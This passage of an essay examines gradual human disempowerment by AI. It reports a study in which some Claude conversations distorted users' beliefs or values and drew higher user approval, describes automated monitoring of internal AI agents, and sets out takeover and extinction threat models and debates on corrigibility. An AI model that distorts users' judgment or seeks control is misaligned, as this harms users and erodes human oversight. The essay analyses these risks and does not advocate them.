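| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
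| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Even a share as small as 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day if the total were 100 million. Moderate or severe potential was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%). Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

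In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though a change in who gives feedback could explain it. If developers train models on users' short-term approval, they may be rewarding the behaviour that users later regret.

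The rates could be too high or too low. The rating model's scores were within one level of human raters' scores over 95% of the time, but random guesses on a four-level scale would be that close about 60% of the time if all levels were equally common. Many users who regret following Claude's advice never come back to say so, so Sharma and colleagues treat the figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound. The study found no distorted value judgments that had taken effect, but these would be the hardest to detect in a single conversation.

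Sharma and colleagues' definition also deliberately leaves out power over one's circumstances. By this standard, a prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values is situationally empowered, and so was a Crow farmer in 1890 who understood exactly what the government had taken. The study therefore can't show whether people are losing self-government. Sharma and colleagues suggest an indirect link, since teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI proposes, the economy and culture could drift away from human values even while people still formally held every job.

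### How much work people delegate to AI

AI companies delegate more work to AI than almost anyone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee it. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90%. It did not work fully autonomously on any of the work Anthropic measured.

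At OpenAI, each researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of AI work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). Without human help, the AI agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that last several hours. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. According to White's letter, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The letter adds that METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with the research, with substantial uncertainty.

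Oversight has also passed partly to machines. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action they take, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month. Checking a billion decisions by hand that month, at ten seconds each, would have required more than 17,000 full-time reviewers.

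Ordinary users direct more of the work themselves. Anthropic reports that in nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and that they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word.

None of these figures measures political control. In the first years after 1765, Indian officials did most of the governing in Bengal, but the Company held the power. Likewise, an AI system could lead nearly all of a company's research and still stop whenever a manager told it to, or it could do very little of the work but hold the one position that gave it control. To assess control, we would need to know who sets the goals, who can stop the systems, and what would be lost by stopping them.

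Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's role in writing laws and in the security forces. A government could also test its dependence on AI directly by switching off the AI systems in one department for a week and seeing what still worked.

### Would aligned AI leave people in control?

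Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly ask why this would happen if AI systems were aligned, meaning that they did what people intended. Wiblin objected in an interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits still go to humans. Duvenaud thinks that even an AI system perfectly aligned with its user would not be enough, because competition would still push everyone towards outcomes that nobody wanted.

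Owning property does not reliably protect people from losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were very wealthy when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Māori owned nearly all of New Zealand in 1840, but settlers later controlled the courts and the parliament that decided what ownership meant. People with aligned AI would have brilliant and honest advisers, which these owners lacked. A hapū (Māori clan) with such an adviser might have foreseen what the land court would do. It would still have needed a way to stop individual members from selling, so advice helps most if it also helps people make binding agreements.

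Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could deal with hard problems much better. In his view, handing decisions to it might increase people's effective control, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. A patient similarly gives up control of an operation to a surgeon to get the result they want. But the patient can usually choose another surgeon, whereas most conquered peoples lost the option of replacing those who made decisions for them. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that people can take back from AI.

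Davidson also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and guesses that such catastrophes are about ten times less likely than ones from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. The historical record of such responses is poor, though Japan responded in time. Mir Qasim and the Māori King movement saw the danger and organised against it, but lost. Capable AI might help people do better than all three, but only if it was still on their side when the problem became obvious.

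A technical answer to gradual disempowerment is corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. A reader's comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility would solve. Corrigibility would certainly help, because people could still reverse course. But a company that paused its systems would still fall behind rivals that didn't, and corrigibility does not determine who can make the corrections, so it could leave a few owners in complete control.

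### Could it happen without a takeover?

The historical cases offer little support for a wholly peaceful loss of control. In Bengal and New Zealand, the newcomers gained much of their control through purchases, debts and treaties, but they also fought and won wars. Jaisalmer gave up its foreign policy by treaty in 1818, when the East India Company's army already dominated the region. The English monarchy lost a civil war, and Charles I was executed, though its decline is sometimes cited as a peaceful one. Better precedents for a peaceful loss come from within societies, as when industrialists overtook aristocrats, most of whom stayed rich.

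So a gradual loss of control may be more likely to enable a takeover than to happen instead of one. A government that had already handed its administration and defences to AI systems would be much easier to overthrow. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2019 argument by Paul Christiano, in which a slow catastrophe gives way to sudden breakdowns as influence-seeking patterns come to dominate.

People would not necessarily survive a gradual loss of control, either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes long human survival as unlikely once AI systems controlled the future and most of its resources. Kulveit and colleagues also think extinction is plausible, because people need a lot of land and energy to live well. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction,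 through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. The colonial cases suggest that people who had lost control of their land and food were badly placed to survive the next drought or epidemic.

### What governments mean by human control

Several government statements in November 2026, like some earlier ones, called for human control of AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI. He feared a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check developers' work, and AI serves the public good.

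Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterward.

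A future in which everyone survived under AI rule would violate all of these principles, though it would not count as a catastrophe in a forecast of deaths. The principles are much less clear about gradual disempowerment. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, but "human control" could also describe a world run by five company directors, or even a cabinet that signs whatever its AI systems draft because none of its members or staff still know how to write an alternative. Such a cabinet would hold office without governing, as the nawabs of Bengal did for more than a century.

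Speed makes this harder to correct through elections. Claude went from leading 1% of Anthropic's research to leading 26% in five months, while most voters can change their government only once every four or five years. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's remark that even self-improving AI cannot hold elections sooner than a constitution allows, which was meant to show that life would not speed up everywhere at once.
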